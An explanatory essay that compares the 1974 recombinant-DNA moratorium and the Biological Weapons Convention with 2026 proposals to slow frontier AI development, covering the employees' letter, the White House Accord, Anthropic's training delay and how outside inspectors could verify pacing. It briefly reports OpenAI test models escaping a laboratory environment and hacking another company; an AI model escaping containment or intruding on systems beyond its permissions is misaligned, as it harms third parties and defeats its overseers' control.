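Biologists agreed among themselves to put off experiments that some of them wanted to do. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape, and he postponed the work. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found an easy way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria. With this method, many laboratories could soon have tried similar experiments.

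In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and no violation came to light. It ended in February 1975, when some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous, and kept a ban on the riskiest. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants.

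A biologist who broke the moratorium might have beaten others to a discovery, but would have had to publish to get credit, and publishing would have exposed the violation. Biologists also lost little by waiting a few months while everyone else waited.

Commercial competition soon tested the rules. In 1977 several teams were trying to make bacteria produce insulin. One at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and the public learned of the breach months later. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, avoided the strict rules on human DNA by building its human insulin gene from chemicals, and it succeeded in 1978. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with keeping research from running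 ahead of safety, but adds that commercial rivals hold back much less readily than scientific ones. The insulin race fits that view, although the test was short. The danger came to look much smaller than Berg had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States gave up little by doing so. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American research might also have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Grace herself suggests that countries may have held back because such weapons aren't very useful.

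The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug industry. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some Western scientists found plausible for years. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik,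 defected to Britain in 1989.

Without inspectors, the treaty also failed to reassure the Soviet Union, which was cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States was secretly making biological weapons too, until he toured American sites in 1991. The United States suspected Soviet cheating for years but never restarted its own programme, since its nuclear weapons allowed it to tolerate the risk.

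Low value made restraint easier in both cases, but the biologists had other advantages. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and success would have been public. The Soviet programme had thousands of trained scientists, but they worked in secret under state control, so the professional norms that helped at Asilomar had little force. AI has only a few leading developers, as gene-splicing did in 1974, but leading in AI is worth far more, and companies can use their strongest models without publishing.

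### A letter and a call to slow down

Between July and November 2026, AI companies and their employees took several steps towards restraint. None of these steps carries a penalty.

| Step in 2026 | What it commits anyone to do |
|---|---|
| **Employees' letter, 28 July** | Nothing. It asks the US government to support work on tools for pacing |
| **Amodei's call, 12 September** | Anthropic, and then OpenAI, will give outside evaluators access like an employee's |
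| **White House Accord, 29 September** | Six companies will set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and oversight by a board committee |
| **Anthropic's measures, 30 November** | Anthropic will start its next large training run in January at the earliest, and will keep each new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days |
| **OpenAI's proposal, 30 November** | OpenAI will publish its progress on one measure of capability |

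In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter warning that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a laboratory environment and hacked another company (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

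Unlike Berg and his colleagues, who had named the experiments they would give up, the 2026 signatories gave up nothing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi thinks this helped them get so many signatures, since people could support preparing to slow down without agreeing that it was time to do so. The signatories' comments show how much they disagreed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, valued the letter for creating common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, which is useful in a stag hunt even without a promise.

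By August, Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, though no formal agreement required it. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, considers several explanations, including fear of what the models could do, a wish to limit spending and a shortage of computing power. Two companies facing the same problem may slow down at the same time without cooperating.

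Amodei's September plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. As Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out, this step lets outsiders check what Anthropic does but does not amount to slowing down.

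Rivals gave the plan more praise than commitments. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* quotes Altman's reply from the same day, in which he agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not back any specific policy. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman's promise is the clearest case in 2026 of one company matching another's restraint, although it concerned evaluators' access rather than the pace of development.

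Even that promise has proved hard to keep in full. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that the companies have let evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, have not given them everything an employee would see. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Pacing as Amodei describes it does not rule out releases, but these gave outsiders little reason to think that anyone had slowed down.

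### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was the first joint commitment. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

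Each company has a lot of freedom in how it does this. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Companies do not have to publish their audit results. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei told reporters that it was only a start.

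Gan observes that the Accord audits safety but lets each company develop as fast as it likes, so it does not slow the race in his model. Audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work, but racing labs would offset part of the gain by moving more computing power into capability research. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept their old speed, but only to 66 per cent with this shift. Making the Accord's four layers legally binding would still not limit how fast companies develop.

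Gan's model does not test whether the audits would work. An auditor who can already see how a company trains its models might later be able to check whether the company obeys a limit on speed, so the Accord could make a stronger agreement easier to verify.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's limit

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The government could block the training or use of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. None of these requirements would be binding unless Congress passed them.

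Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

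Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is at most about 7 per cent of the delay's length, which is at least 42 days. A small figure is plausible because Anthropic's other research continues, its computing power can go to other uses, and another company may reach those capabilities first. But the estimate measures only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the delay could reduce the danger by more than a three-day postponement would.

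Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can confirm the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date and decides when the work is done. But Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement to investors could bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved some date.

The 14-day wait is also short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic will go through six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. At the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, they would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he hoped for in September. Both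 totals overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

OpenAI's Altman and Brockman propose that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise each limit only when developers can show that their safeguards are good enough. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

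The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that passed it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its systems became much more capable. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals were following similar standards.

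### Opposition, and the charge of protecting incumbents

A general halt to development has little support from the people who could bring one about. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson oppose one for fear of losing ground to China, and Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The dispute in Washington is therefore mostly about whether to slow development by law or let the companies police themselves.

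Opponents also say that safety rules protect the companies that ask for them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's leading AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. But a sincere proposal can still keep competitors out. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made that objection to Amodei's November plan. He argued that regulating only frontier companies, which can afford large legal teams, would let the incumbents write the rules and shut others out.

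The charge fits some of the proposed rules better than others. Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up would escape them until it had nearly caught up. Audits and resident evaluators would then cost it a larger share of its income than they would cost a big company. A waiting period could have the opposite effect if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does, because the leader would wait while the others caught up.

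Competitors that agree among themselves to slow their products' improvement can look like a cartel. Infobae reports that Amodei's plan for coordination would need a government exemption from antitrust law. Gan thinks regulators can distinguish limits on research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

### What inspectors would have to see

In June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each posted inspectors outside a missile plant in the other country. The inspectors could count missiles and measure what left the gates. An AI model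 is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, so inspectors would have to watch how companies make and use it.

To confirm that a company has delayed a large training run, its rivals would need to know what its chips are doing. Satellite pictures and electricity bills can reveal a big data centre, but they don't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need records from the machines, or people inside the company. They would also need to know about all the company's computing power, including any it rents elsewhere.

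A waiting period is harder to check, because it forbids certain uses of a model that already exists. Evaluators would have to see who is using the model and for what. Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its 14-day rule and decides itself which work qualifies, but the same experiment can often serve both safety and capability research.

The speed of detection matters too. Suppose a new model would double the pace of a company's research, and the law requires the company to wait 90 days before using it. A company that secretly uses the model throughout the wait does work that would otherwise have taken 180 days, and gains 90 days on a rival that obeys. If evaluators catch it after 30 days, it gains only 30 days.

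Unreleased models make all of this harder, because a company's best model may be months ahead of the best one it sells. One of the two OpenAI models in the July incident was a more capable, unreleased model. Outsiders learned what it could do after it had helped break into another company, much as the deaths at Sverdlovsk revealed something about the Soviet programme. A limit based on perplexity or any other test would work only if the company handed over its strongest model, and an evaluator who sees only the models a company chooses to show cannot rule out a better one.

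Evaluators with good access can learn things that outsiders cannot. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei's September plan would let such evaluators publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval, though the company could remove sensitive information. If every leading developer allowed this, each would have some evidence of how fast its rivals were progressing.

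Chinese and American officials would be less likely to trust evaluators licensed by the other government, and both sides might fear that foreign inspectors would steal the models they were checking. The Biological Weapons Convention ran into a similar difficulty in 2001, when the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, arguing that they would expose government and commercial secrets without catching a determined cheat.
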